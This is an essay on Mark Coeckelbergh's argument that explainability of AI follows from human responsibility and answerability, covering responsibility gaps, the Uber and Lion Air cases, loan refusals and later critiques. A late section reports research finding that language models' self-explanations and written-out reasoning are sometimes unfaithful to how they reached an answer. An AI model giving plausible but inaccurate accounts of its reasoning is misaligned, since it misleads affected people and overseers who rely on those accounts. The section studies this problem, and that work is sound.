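# Mark Coeckelbergh's Relational Justification of AI Explainability

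## Responsibility for what AI does: control and knowledge

Mark Coeckelbergh's relational justification of explainability is an argument in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) about why people should be able to explain the decisions they make with its help. Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, set it out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. The paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, online on 24 October 2019 and in print in August 2020. Many people were already calling for transparent and explainable AI, but Coeckelbergh thought they often neglected to say why explainability matters. He gives two reasons, both based on an account of responsibility much older than computers. People who act through AI need explanations to know what they are doing, and they also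 owe answers to the people their decisions affect.

### Aristotle's two conditions

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people are praised or blamed for voluntary actions, but pardoned and sometimes pitied for involuntary ones. An action is involuntary if it is forced, as when the wind carries a man off or other men have him in their power, or if it is done in ignorance of the particular circumstances. A voluntary action therefore starts in an agent who knows those circumstances.

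Philosophers now usually turn this into two conditions, both of which a responsible person has to meet. Under the control condition, she caused the action and had enough control over it. Under the epistemic condition, she knew, or could have known, what she was doing. If a driver hits someone, it matters whether she caused the accident, whether she acted voluntarily, and whether she understood what she was doing when, say, she picked up her phone to text. Coeckelbergh calls the one who acts or decides, and who is responsible for it, the agent of responsibility, or responsibility agent.

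Coeckelbergh assumes that machines cannot be responsible agents. He grants that AI systems can act and decide, that what they do can matter morally, and that advanced ones may look like responsible agents. But he takes them to lack freedom and consciousness, and without those it makes no sense to demand that they act voluntarily or knowingly. He calls them "a-responsible", meaning that they can be neither responsible nor irresponsible. He does not argue for this assumption, and he leaves open whether machines are excluded for metaphysical reasons or only by social convention. Other philosophers have proposed treating some machines as moral agents, or spreading responsibility over networks of humans and machines, but he sets those proposals aside "in order to clear the ground".

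The assumption leaves humans as the only candidates for responsibility, but it doesn't guarantee that any human qualifies. Coeckelbergh writes that responsibility for what AI does "remains and should remain" with the people who develop and use it. The assumption alone can't support that claim, because there may be nobody involved who had both the control and the knowledge. He recognizes this difficulty, and much of the paper surveys the ways in which humans can lack one or the other.

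### Problems with control

The best-known worry about control comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily, Matthias points out, the operator of a machine is responsible for it as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual separates these responsibilities, because it describes what the machine will do and so transfers control to the operator. This arrangement fails when a machine goes on learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on things that happened after it left the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed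 for what it did.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define responsibility gaps and whether any exist. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines them as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much anyone can assign under the leading theories. By that definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame.

In Coeckelbergh's account, people often lose control because machines act too fast for them to intervene. An automated missile defence may be the only way to respond in time to an attack that comes with little or no warning. Software that blocks cyberattacks also has to act quickly, and in high-frequency trading people have handed financial transactions over to machines. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Neither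 has much control if the event is over before a person can react. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was not a realistic option, but Coeckelbergh asks whether society should build systems that leave no room for human agency. An obvious reply is that somebody chose to switch the missile defence on and had plenty of time to think about it. Coeckelbergh's view that humans stay responsible for what they delegate seems to need something like this reply, but he doesn't work out how far people who make such a choice are responsible for a later, unforeseen result.

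Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people contributed to the outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh's main example is the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car operated by Uber in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He lists those who might be responsible: the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the driver's seat, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona as regulator.

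The US National Transportation Safety Board later reported, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to perform emergency braking and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency",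 the tendency of people who supervise a machine to become less attentive.

The criminal courts dealt with only one of these parties, the operator. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, but prosecutors had already declined to charge the company. The case illustrates how hard it is to divide responsibility when several parties bear some of it. It is a less clear example of a responsibility gap, since the operator was in a position to watch the road and didn't.

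One response is to speak of distributed responsibility, as the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi did in 2018. Coeckelbergh likes the concept but points out that it doesn't settle how much responsibility each party bears. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist and misogynistic messages on Twitter in 2016 after users interacted with it, which raises the question of whether the users were as responsible as the designers. One published analysis held that responsibility lay mainly with the designers, the developers and those who decided to release the bot. Coeckelbergh isn't sure why the users should bear so much less of it. A more practical obstacle is that the parties to an accident often have an interest in misdescribing their own part in it.

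Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the problem of many hands. A technical system has many interacting parts, some of them not AI, and a failure may come from one part or from the connection between two. He mentions Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. When he wrote, a faulty sensor was only a suggested cause. Indonesia's final report came out on 25 October 2019, one day after his paper, and supports his point. Molloy (2019) writes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the report listed nine contributing factors. One was that MCAS, a flight-control program on the aircraft, relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so one bad reading could make it respond wrongly. Another was a gap in the maintenance log, which left the ground crew and the pilots unaware of earlier problems. An investigator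 said that the crash would not have happened without any one of the nine. The report also cautioned that the list did not show how much each factor had contributed, which anyone dividing up responsibility would want to know.

Many developers may have written parts of a program over the years, in different companies. Machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from data, also involves the people who gave the data, not always knowingly, and those who collected, processed, sold or analysed it. A face recognition program built for medicine can end up with the police. Without a record of this history, nobody can trace who did what, so Coeckelbergh treats traceability as a practical condition of responsibility. The user may not even know that she is using AI, which makes it hard to call her use of it voluntary.

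### Problems with knowledge

Aristotle lists what a person can be ignorant of when acting: who he is, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, what instrument he is using, to what end, and in what manner. He adds that only a madman could be ignorant of all of them. His examples of ignorance about the instrument are a man who mistakenly thinks that his spear has a button on its point, or that the stone in his hand is pumice.

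Modern philosophers tend to use a different list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), on which Coeckelbergh draws, distinguishes awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives, but does not list awareness of the instrument separately. Coeckelbergh wants to restore it, because anyone who thinks about technology should care whether people know the tool they are using.

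The other kinds of ignorance matter for AI too. People who build or use a system usually know what they want from it, but they may not know that the data contain a bias, or that the system will deny someone a loan only because of the neighbourhood he lives in. The developer of a trading algorithm may not know that the trades push up food prices for people far away. Coeckelbergh also complains that Aristotle and many of his modern successors left out "with whom" from the list of things a person can be ignorant of, although a manager who uses AI often cannot say who else had a part in making it, or what they intended.

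But machine learning makes a special difference to ignorance of the instrument. In older, symbolic AI, experts wrote down the rules, and anyone could follow them, for instance along a decision tree, to see how the program reached a decision. A neural network has no such rules to read. Matthias explains that it stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, and that people can find out what it has learned only by testing how it behaves. Coeckelbergh adds that even the developers, who understand in general how such a system works, cannot say how it arrived at a particular decision about a particular person.

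Coeckelbergh gives three examples. A judge who relies on an AI system to estimate the risk of reoffending cannot explain why it recommends a longer prison sentence. A banker cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing someone credit. A 737 MAX pilot does not know why the aircraft keeps pushing its nose down while he fights to regain control. In each case, Coeckelbergh argues, a person who does not know her instrument well enough does not, in a sense, know what she is doing.

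The pilot's case differs from the judge's and the banker's because Boeing had, and could have printed, the information that the Lion Air pilots lacked. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of the Indonesian investigation as saying that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". On Matthias's account of manuals, one could say that full control of the aircraft never passed to the pilots. For the judge and the banker, there may be no manual that anyone could write. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that his examples are mixed and says that his point holds for advanced automation in general, "machine learning AI or not". That is fair, but the cases need different remedies. Better documentation, which would have told the pilots about MCAS, would not tell the judge why the system scored a particular defendant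 as it did.

People can know what they are doing with a tool without knowing how it works, as most drivers do with a gearbox. Aristotle's own examples also require little knowledge. The man with the stone needs to know only that it is heavy enough to hurt. By that standard, a judge might need to know how often the system's predictions turn out right, and nothing about its inner workings. I think Coeckelbergh's argument survives this objection, though in a narrower form than he gives it. Unlike a driver using a gearbox, the judge treats the score as a reason for keeping someone in prison. If the score depends on the defendant's neighbourhood, she is in effect lengthening a sentence because of an address, without knowing it. Here the system's inner workings change the description of the act itself. They needn't do so for every use of AI, and Coeckelbergh himself asks only that people know their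 instrument sufficiently.

Aristotle treats ignorance of the instrument as an excuse, so the argument might also seem to excuse a judge who relies on opaque AI. Coeckelbergh clearly doesn't intend this, since he calls such reliance morally problematic at the least, and perhaps a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. Aristotle's remarks on punishment suggest an answer. He says that lawmakers punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness, and double the penalties for drunken offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers also deny that culpable ignorance is a complete excuse. Besides, the man with the spear had a false belief, whereas the judge can know that she does not understand the score. Even if no amount of care would let her understand it, she could decline to rely on it. Often, though,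 whoever bought the system for the court will have made that choice, which brings back the problem of many hands.

Coeckelbergh emphasizes prevention more than blame. He says that telling developers and users they ought to know more is not enough, and that the useful question is what would enable them to know it. This leads to his first reason for explainability, which rests on the epistemic condition for responsibility. To be responsible for a decision, the responsibility agent has to know what she is doing, and when she decides with the help of an opaque system, she may not know it well enough unless someone can explain how the system reached its output. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) later built on the same condition in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The condition concerns only the person who decides, so a judge who understood the system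 perfectly would meet it even if she explained nothing to the defendant.

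## Answering to those affected: the argument and its premises

Coeckelbergh's second reason for explainability starts from people like the defendant. He thinks accounts of responsibility usually concentrate on the person who acts and overlook the person she acts upon, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". "Patient" here is the counterpart of "agent" and means someone whom a decision affects, to whom the agent is responsible, and who may ask her for reasons. The agent is answerable if someone has a right to demand reasons from her.

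### The argument in steps

Coeckelbergh never sets his argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Only human beings can be responsible for what AI does.
2. Being responsible for a decision includes being answerable to the people it affects.
3. Being answerable to people means giving them reasons when they rightfully ask why.
4. Someone who relies on an AI system for a decision can give those reasons only if the system is transparent enough.
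5. So anyone who decides with AI owes it to the people affected to be able to explain the decision, and to use a system transparent enough to let her do so.

The conclusion also assumes that if you owe someone something, you shouldn't make yourself unable to provide it. Most people would grant this. For example, a person who has to repay a debt on Friday shouldn't gamble the money away on Thursday. The agent can always comply with the conclusion by deciding without AI.

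The whole argument depends on the claim that responsibility includes answering to those affected. It also assumes that only humans can be responsible, so the agent cannot leave the machine to answer for her. The link between answers and transparency is more open to dispute, and philosophers such as Daniel Tigard and Maximilian Kiener have since examined who must answer for AI and what an answer requires.

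Coeckelbergh takes the question "to whom?" from Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), Duff argues that when we describe someone as responsible, we mean that somebody may call her to answer for something within some social practice. The practice determines what others may ask about. A university teacher answers to her students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religion or politics. In a liberal democracy, people answer to their fellow citizens for crimes, through the courts. In a civil case, the injured person calls the defendant to answer.

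On this account, a person can have the right to an answer without being affected. A burglar answers to citizens, most of whom never notice the burglary. Coeckelbergh borrows Duff's question but answers it differently, with "those affected". He is closer to Duff in a chapter with the philosopher Janina Loh, *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh 2020). It describes the traditional concept of responsibility as having five elements: who is responsible, for what, to which authority, towards which addressee, and by what standards. A thief is responsible for a stolen book to the judge, towards the owner, under the criminal code. The judge calls the thief to account, and the owner is the reason for doing so. In the paper on explainability, the responsibility patient is both the authority and the addressee.

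Coeckelbergh returned to the subject in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2021), where he considers whether responsibility to others, which he calls relational responsibility, is separate from moral responsibility. He treats it as an "aspect of moral responsibility", which makes the argument about explainability more demanding. A banker must then be able to explain a refusal in order to act responsibly at all. If the duty to answer were separate, she might fail to explain the refusal and still be fully responsible in the moral sense.

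In *Relations of Responsibility* (2011), a reply to Duff, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes basic responsibility as the ability to explain oneself, and points out that nobody can owe an ability to anyone. He accepts that in another sense, close to "accountable", a responsible person owes somebody an explanation. But in that sense somebody must have a right to the explanation, and who has it is a further question, so Coeckelbergh can't derive the right from the word "responsible" alone.

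### A refused loan

Coeckelbergh gives the example of a banker who cannot explain a loan refusal, but he doesn't develop it. Suppose a woman applies for a 15,000-euro loan to buy a van for her business. An AI system recommends refusal, the loan officer follows the recommendation, and the applicant asks why.

If the system gives no explanation, the officer can still tell the applicant that the bank uses a scoring system, what information it received, how often its predictions have turned out right, and where to complain. These are reasons for relying on the system, and she could give them to every applicant it turns down. They don't tell this applicant why she was refused when a neighbour with the same income got his loan, or whether the bank has mixed up her record with someone else's. Statistics would not help much. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more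 than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, reports that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying explanations of an event unless a cause comes with them.

Now suppose the system does give a partial explanation: it would have recommended approval if the applicant had not missed a credit card payment in March. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), advocates of such explanations argue that they help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result next time. The applicant can reply that she made the payment and the bank lost it, and the officer can check. She would have little use for a counterfactual she can't act on, such as that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older. The same paper warns that explanations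 of this kind may give people a misleading sense of control.

The officer may also learn from a partial explanation that she has no good answer to give. If the applicant's neighbourhood tipped the score, she knows why the system recommended refusal but has no reason she could decently offer. Coeckelbergh asks whether people need explanations or reasons, and when an explanation can count as a reason, but he says that much the same holds for both and does not pursue the distinction. In the loan case the two differ, because the cause of the output is a reason for the refusal only if the officer is prepared to defend it as one.

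The applicant needs to know which facts about her made the difference, so that she can correct them if they are wrong. She also needs to know whether the bank would defend those facts as grounds for refusing her, what she could change, and who can reconsider the decision. She doesn't need to see the inside of a neural network to learn any of this. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which fits these needs well.

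Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. If she is right, Coeckelbergh's argument still stands, but it would then imply that the bank should stop using such systems for loans rather than explain them better.

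### How much the system has to show

Technical explainability is what people can learn from an AI system about how it reached an output. For Coeckelbergh, it matters ethically "in the service of" the explanation that a human gives. He thinks humans who use AI can give such explanations if and only if the system is transparent enough for this purpose and they are willing, able and educated enough to imagine and understand what the people affected might ask. For example, a loan officer can't explain a decision using a chart that only the system's data scientists understand. Even if the chart is clear, it doesn't help the applicant if the officer reads from a script. Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they want, since few engineers could guess this on their own.

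Coeckelbergh relies on Miller to show that transparency needn't be absolute. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, such as why a loan was refused instead of approved. They rarely expect the complete cause, and are content with one or two of the many causes. Explaining is also social, because people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener believes. He concludes that we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than we ask of anyone else. A loan officer who worked without a computer couldn't have listed every influence on her judgement either.

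Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss how this freedom to select can mislead people. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people pick. An officer might mention the applicant's short credit history because it sounds respectable, even though their neighbourhood counted for more. The applicant might well be satisfied with that explanation. So "transparent enough" should mean at least that the officer can tell which causes mattered most before she chooses among them.

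Miller hoped that his findings would help engineers build machines that explain themselves. Coeckelbergh instead takes them to suggest that machines may explain badly because they don't sufficiently understand the social side of explanation. Conversational AI has improved greatly since he wrote this, and a chatbot might now explain a refusal more patiently than a bank employee would. But his argument still holds if machines explain well. If only humans can be responsible, the applicant is entitled to an answer from a person who can take responsibility for the decision.

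Coeckelbergh worries that very fast automation threatens answerability as well as control, because "the 'Why?' always comes too late". Taken literally, this worry would apply to almost any decision, since people nearly always ask why afterwards. Engineers can also often reconstruct from a log what a fast system did. The more serious problem is that nobody weighed the reasons before the system acted, so a human can explain the event afterwards without having had any reasons of her own for it.

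One reply is that people can answer for the rules they set in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that handles dozens of a professor's messages an hour and cuts a student off from supervision by declining one meeting after another. The professor can't review every message without losing the benefit of having the agent. They argue that she must still answer to the student, because she wrote the agent's instructions and could take precautions against this type of harm. That seems right for email, but it would be less comforting if a missile defence system shot down an airliner and the families learned that the rules were sensible and that no human had considered that aircraft. Coeckelbergh asks only that society reflect on whether to allow such systems, and his argument doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

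### One reason or two

Coeckelbergh's first argument for explainability was that people must know what they are doing. The argument from answerability relies on a separate duty to answer to those affected. A judge who understands her AI system perfectly but refuses to explain the sentence to the defendant knows what she is doing and still wrongs him. But this example doesn't yet give a further reason to make AI explainable, because her system is already explainable and the fault is entirely hers.

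A better test is a loan officer who knows enough to use a system responsibly but too little to answer for it. She has seen good evidence that it predicts defaults accurately and doesn't penalise people for where they live. Arguably, she knows what she is doing when she relies on it, but she still can't tell the woman who wanted a van why her application was refused. If the bank ought to get a more transparent system anyway, it ought to do so for the applicant's sake. Anyone who thinks the officer doesn't know what she is doing until she can explain each score will find no difference between the two arguments here. The answerability argument therefore adds most for those who set the standard of knowledge fairly low.

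The reverse case is a man with no dependants who lets an opaque program invest his spare savings. His decision affects practically nobody else, so there is no responsibility patient to ask him about it. He still has a reason to understand the program, because he should know what he is doing with his money. Saying that he answers to himself would stretch an argument that was supposed to be about other people, although Duff allows that people sometimes answer only to their own conscience.

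Duff also separates answering from blame, which makes the two arguments more independent than Coeckelbergh suggests. Suppose I damage your property in a way I couldn't have foreseen. My ignorance may clear me of blame, but I should still apologise and perhaps explain what I was doing. In Duff's view, then, I can have something to answer for even though I fail the epistemic condition. Likewise, a banker could owe the applicant an answer about a system that nobody could have explained to the banker.

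These cases support Coeckelbergh's weak claim that answerability gives an additional justification for explainability. In the abstract, he hints at a stronger claim by calling this justification "additional, if not primary". In the body of the paper, he calls the relation between agent and patient "primary, ethically speaking", but there he is comparing it with technology, treating the human relation as the end and technical explainability as a means to it. That could be true even if knowing what one is doing mattered just as much as answering for it. To show that answerability is the primary justification, Coeckelbergh would have to argue that agents need knowledge mainly because they may have to answer to others, and the man with his savings is a counterexample.

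The chapter with Loh, which draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, gives the strong claim more support. For Levinas, responsibility begins when another person faces me and calls for a response, before any question of my control or knowledge arises. Coeckelbergh and Loh call this a strong relational view and contrast it with Duff's, which they consider thin because it still starts from the agent. If Levinas is right, the patient does come first. But they say that they are exploring this view rather than defending it. In his 2021 article, Coeckelbergh acknowledges that it is hard to see relational responsibility as merely an aspect of moral responsibility if one follows Levinas, but he assumes that it is an aspect for the rest of the article, so he has argued only for the weak claim.

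### Who may ask

Even the weak claim needs an account of who has a right to ask. Coeckelbergh says that patients can rightfully demand an explanation "since they are affected by it". Being affected can't be enough by itself. If the bank lends money to a new bakery, the baker across the street may lose half his customers, but he has no right to hear why the bank approved the loan. A man whose marriage proposal is turned down is deeply affected, but the woman doesn't owe him her reasons. Elsewhere Coeckelbergh writes of someone who "rightfully and reasonably asks", which excludes such cases but gives no way to recognise them.

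Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, gives an example of a demand that fails. If I miss a drink with a friend for no good reason, I must answer to my friend, but I can tell a stranger who takes me to task that it is none of her business. Duff adds that people who call others to account must listen seriously to the answer and be ready to answer in turn. Gardner is more suspicious of such demands, which he thinks people often use to bully others. He also distinguishes a right to receive an explanation from a right to require one. The applicant might have the first without the second, for instance if the bank had to explain every refusal in writing but didn't have to respond to her questions.

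Duff and Gardner disagree about where such rights come from. Duff thinks they normally rest on an existing relationship, such as friendship or shared citizenship, while Gardner doubts that one is always necessary. The loan applicant has a good claim on either view, because the bank invited her to apply, took her data and made a judgement about her. Baum and colleagues suggest that the people with standing to demand an answer are those whose interests the decision-maker's role required protecting. This test includes the applicant and excludes the baker. Coeckelbergh could adopt it without giving up much of his view, but he would have to say that being affected matters only in combination with a role.

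Other philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that people subject to algorithmic decisions have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that demanding what they call thick explanations would make decisions worse wherever people have to discover the criteria as they go. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify an explanation in particular settings. Their argument is a problem for anyone who infers a duty to explain directly from the fact that a decision affects someone, but less so for the woman who wanted a van, because a bank can state most of its lending criteria in advance and she can appeal to fairness.

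The group of moral patients also grows quickly. In the case of an air crash, Coeckelbergh counts the passengers, their families and friends, the rest of the crew and the airline's managers. He also mentions people far away whose food becomes more expensive because of a trading algorithm. By the end of the paper, "all people are the moral patients". A trading firm can't explain each transaction to everyone who buys bread, but it could explain its general practice to a regulator acting for them. This is roughly the division of labour between judge and owner in the case of the stolen book. As the group grows, explanations therefore have to become more general, and fewer people can ask for them in person.

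Coeckelbergh allows others to ask for an explanation on a patient's behalf. This is essential for small children, the dead, and people who don't know that an AI system was involved in their case. He doesn't say who may take on this role, although a relative, a newspaper and a rival company might all claim to speak for the same patient.

The paper's ending also makes the most sense if representatives can receive explanations on behalf of those affected. Coeckelbergh says earlier that explanation is a relation between humans, because only they can ask for, give and understand explanations. Yet his conclusion calls for AI experts who can explain their actions to "human and nonhuman moral patients". A cow cannot understand an explanation of an automated milking system, but a vet or an animal welfare inspector can ask the farmer why the system left a lame cow unmilked, and the farmer owes that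 person an answer because of what happened to the cow. Coeckelbergh and Loh similarly say that humans have to speak for beings that cannot speak for themselves. On this reading the cow can be a responsibility patient, but "owed to those affected" is no longer quite accurate, because someone other than the cow receives the explanation.

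## Who must answer, and whether an answer needs an explanation

The inspector who asks about the lame cow stands in for the one affected. According to Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Coeckelbergh also has a human stand in for the AI system and answer to the person it has affected. Tigard calls this human a proxy. Tigard agrees that responsibility is a relation between an agent and a patient, but thinks that with a proxy the patient loses the direct exchange that made the relational view attractive.

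Coeckelbergh wrote before Tigard and later critics, so he doesn't answer them directly. Some passages in his paper contain a reply, but for other objections a defender has to supply one.

### Asking the machine

Tigard takes his idea of the exchange from the philosopher Michael McKenna, who in 2012 described holding someone responsible as a conversation with three stages. First, in the "moral contribution", the agent does or fails to do something that has moral meaning. The patient then responds with a "moral address", such as an angry question. Finally, in the "moral account", the agent can offer an excuse or a justification, or admit that she did wrong. For example, a man doesn't collect his sister from the station, she rings to ask where he is, and he says that his car broke down, or that he forgot and is sorry. If a machine makes the moral contribution and a company's spokesman gives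 the moral account, the patient gets no answer from whatever affected her.

Tigard therefore proposes "technological answerability", a device's capacity to recognise a human demand for an answer and respond to it. He imagines an elderly woman who notices her lights dimming and asks her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. A music app might tell a listener that it played a new band because she liked similar music before, or because the record label paid for it.

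Tigard distinguishes answers from technical explanations. Few listeners want to hear how a signal passed through a neural network. Between people, too, an answer needn't give the cause. Someone who asks a friend why he always chews with his mouth open would accept "Sorry, I have a cold" and doesn't want to hear that he has to breathe while eating.

Tigard accepts that machines aren't moral agents and don't have reasons as humans do. He claims only that there is some reason to build the capacity to answer into certain devices, mainly those that people use directly and often. Some users may find the answers superficial. Others may be deceived by them and end up understanding less than before, so he wants machine answers to remain distinguishable from human ones.

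These concessions give Coeckelbergh a good reply, although he doesn't make it himself. A proxy stands in for an agent, and Tigard grants that the machine isn't a moral agent. The loan officer decided to refuse the loan, with the system's help, so the applicant who questions her is already talking to the agent. "Proxy" fits better where nobody decided the particular case, as with the dimmed lights. Coeckelbergh does have an answer for such cases, since he allows technical answers in the service of human ones. With the music app, for example, a listener who learns that the label paid may then ask why the company sells recommendations, and only people at the company can answer for that.

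### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Tigard had to imagine machines that answer such questions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do so on demand, so it matters whether their answers are true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations with plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable.

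A model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it produced that answer, because it generates the explanation afterwards in a separate computation. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The model may instead infer a plausible explanation from the answer itself.

One way to test for this is to change a single detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model judges Jordan's conduct, then judges it again after the researchers insert the word "secretly". If the judgement changes but the explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation has left out something that mattered. But such tests are hard to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model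 can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and that removing a comma sometimes changes its output.

The results so far are mixed, but they don't support dismissing these explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had some models predict how others would behave, with and without the others' explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, like the one about the missed credit card payment, that models gave of their own predictions. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no consistent benefit from size once models passed a modest level of ability.

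Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined this reasoning on standard test questions, without planting misleading hints. A typical warning sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to think at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

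A bank should check explanations of this quality before passing them on. Suppose a chatbot tells the applicant that she was refused because of her credit card debt. She pays it off and applies again, and the system refuses her for a reason the chatbot never mentioned. She would have been better off with no answer. The loan officer could have caught the mistake by rerunning the application without the debt. Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss such checks, but they fit his view that the human must be able to vouch for the answer.

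Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, think faithfulness matters less than this suggests. In their view, accountability has always meant judging the account given, because nobody can observe the process inside. They fine-tuned three models on examples that break social norms, and the models' stated reasons shifted from safety towards self-interest. An auditor could therefore learn something about a model's training even from reasons it made up afterwards. This is less useful to the applicant. When a loan officer says that income was the problem, she commits herself to some extent, and she will have to explain herself again if she still refuses after the applicant's income rises. A model's stated reason doesn't commit anyone in this way unless the bank adopts it.

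### Answerable without an explanation

Coeckelbergh's argument needs a link between answering and transparency. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener weakens this link by arguing that people can be answerable without being able to explain much. This objection applies even if humans give all the answers.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver takes every precaution anyone could expect but, through bad luck, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the parents may still demand an answer from him. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. She needn't have been at fault, which is why he calls this "strict moral answerability". It differs from strict liability in law because the driver can escape blame by showing that he took due care.

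The argument builds on an idea of Gardner's. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to the driver's obligation to guard against accidents. The driver met it, but the child still died. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents. The next best thing is to face them, tell them what happened, and assure them that he was careful. Kiener adds that they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it, so his answer can't be valuable only for the information in it.

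Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement the driver should revise. One could also hold that the driver owes the parents kindness without being responsible for anything. Kiener responds that a fair practice of answering, whatever one calls that practice, would leave little need for other kinds of responsibility.

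For AI, his account replaces the responsibility gap with what he calls responsibility abundance. Suppose Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and so are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed to it. The size of someone's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one. This creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

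Kiener writes that answerability "is not identical to explainability". If an apology or a few honest words can be enough, Coeckelbergh seems to lose his reason for demanding transparent systems. The best reply, which he doesn't give, is that having a duty to answer is different from fulfilling it. The duty may not depend on being able to explain, but a good answer often does. The driver can say little more than that he was careful, and there may be nothing more to know. The loan officer, however, made a deliberate decision that she could still reverse, and telling the applicant that the bank did its best doesn't give a reason for refusing the loan.

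Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply strict answerability to a professor whose email agent cut a student off from supervision. Shoemaker would object that the professor had no opportunity to respond to a harm she couldn't foresee, but they think her earlier chance to take precautions is enough to make her answerable. The student's right to an answer comes from the professor's role, so the student has that right even if the professor can't reconstruct what led the agent to decline each meeting.

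She can answer by justifying the pattern, showing that the agent rightly put urgent commitments first. Or she can offer the excuse that, although her instructions should have distinguished supervision from routine requests, she couldn't reasonably have known this. She might also show that the agent didn't cause the problem, or that her role didn't require her to prevent it. If none of this is true, she can acknowledge what happened or apologise.

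Most of these answers require her to know something about what the agent did. She can't justify its priorities without knowing what they were. If the agent didn't follow her instructions, she can't blame a gap in them, and the company that supplied it may have to answer. Only the apology requires almost no knowledge, but a student who received just an apology would reasonably wonder whether the same thing will happen again.

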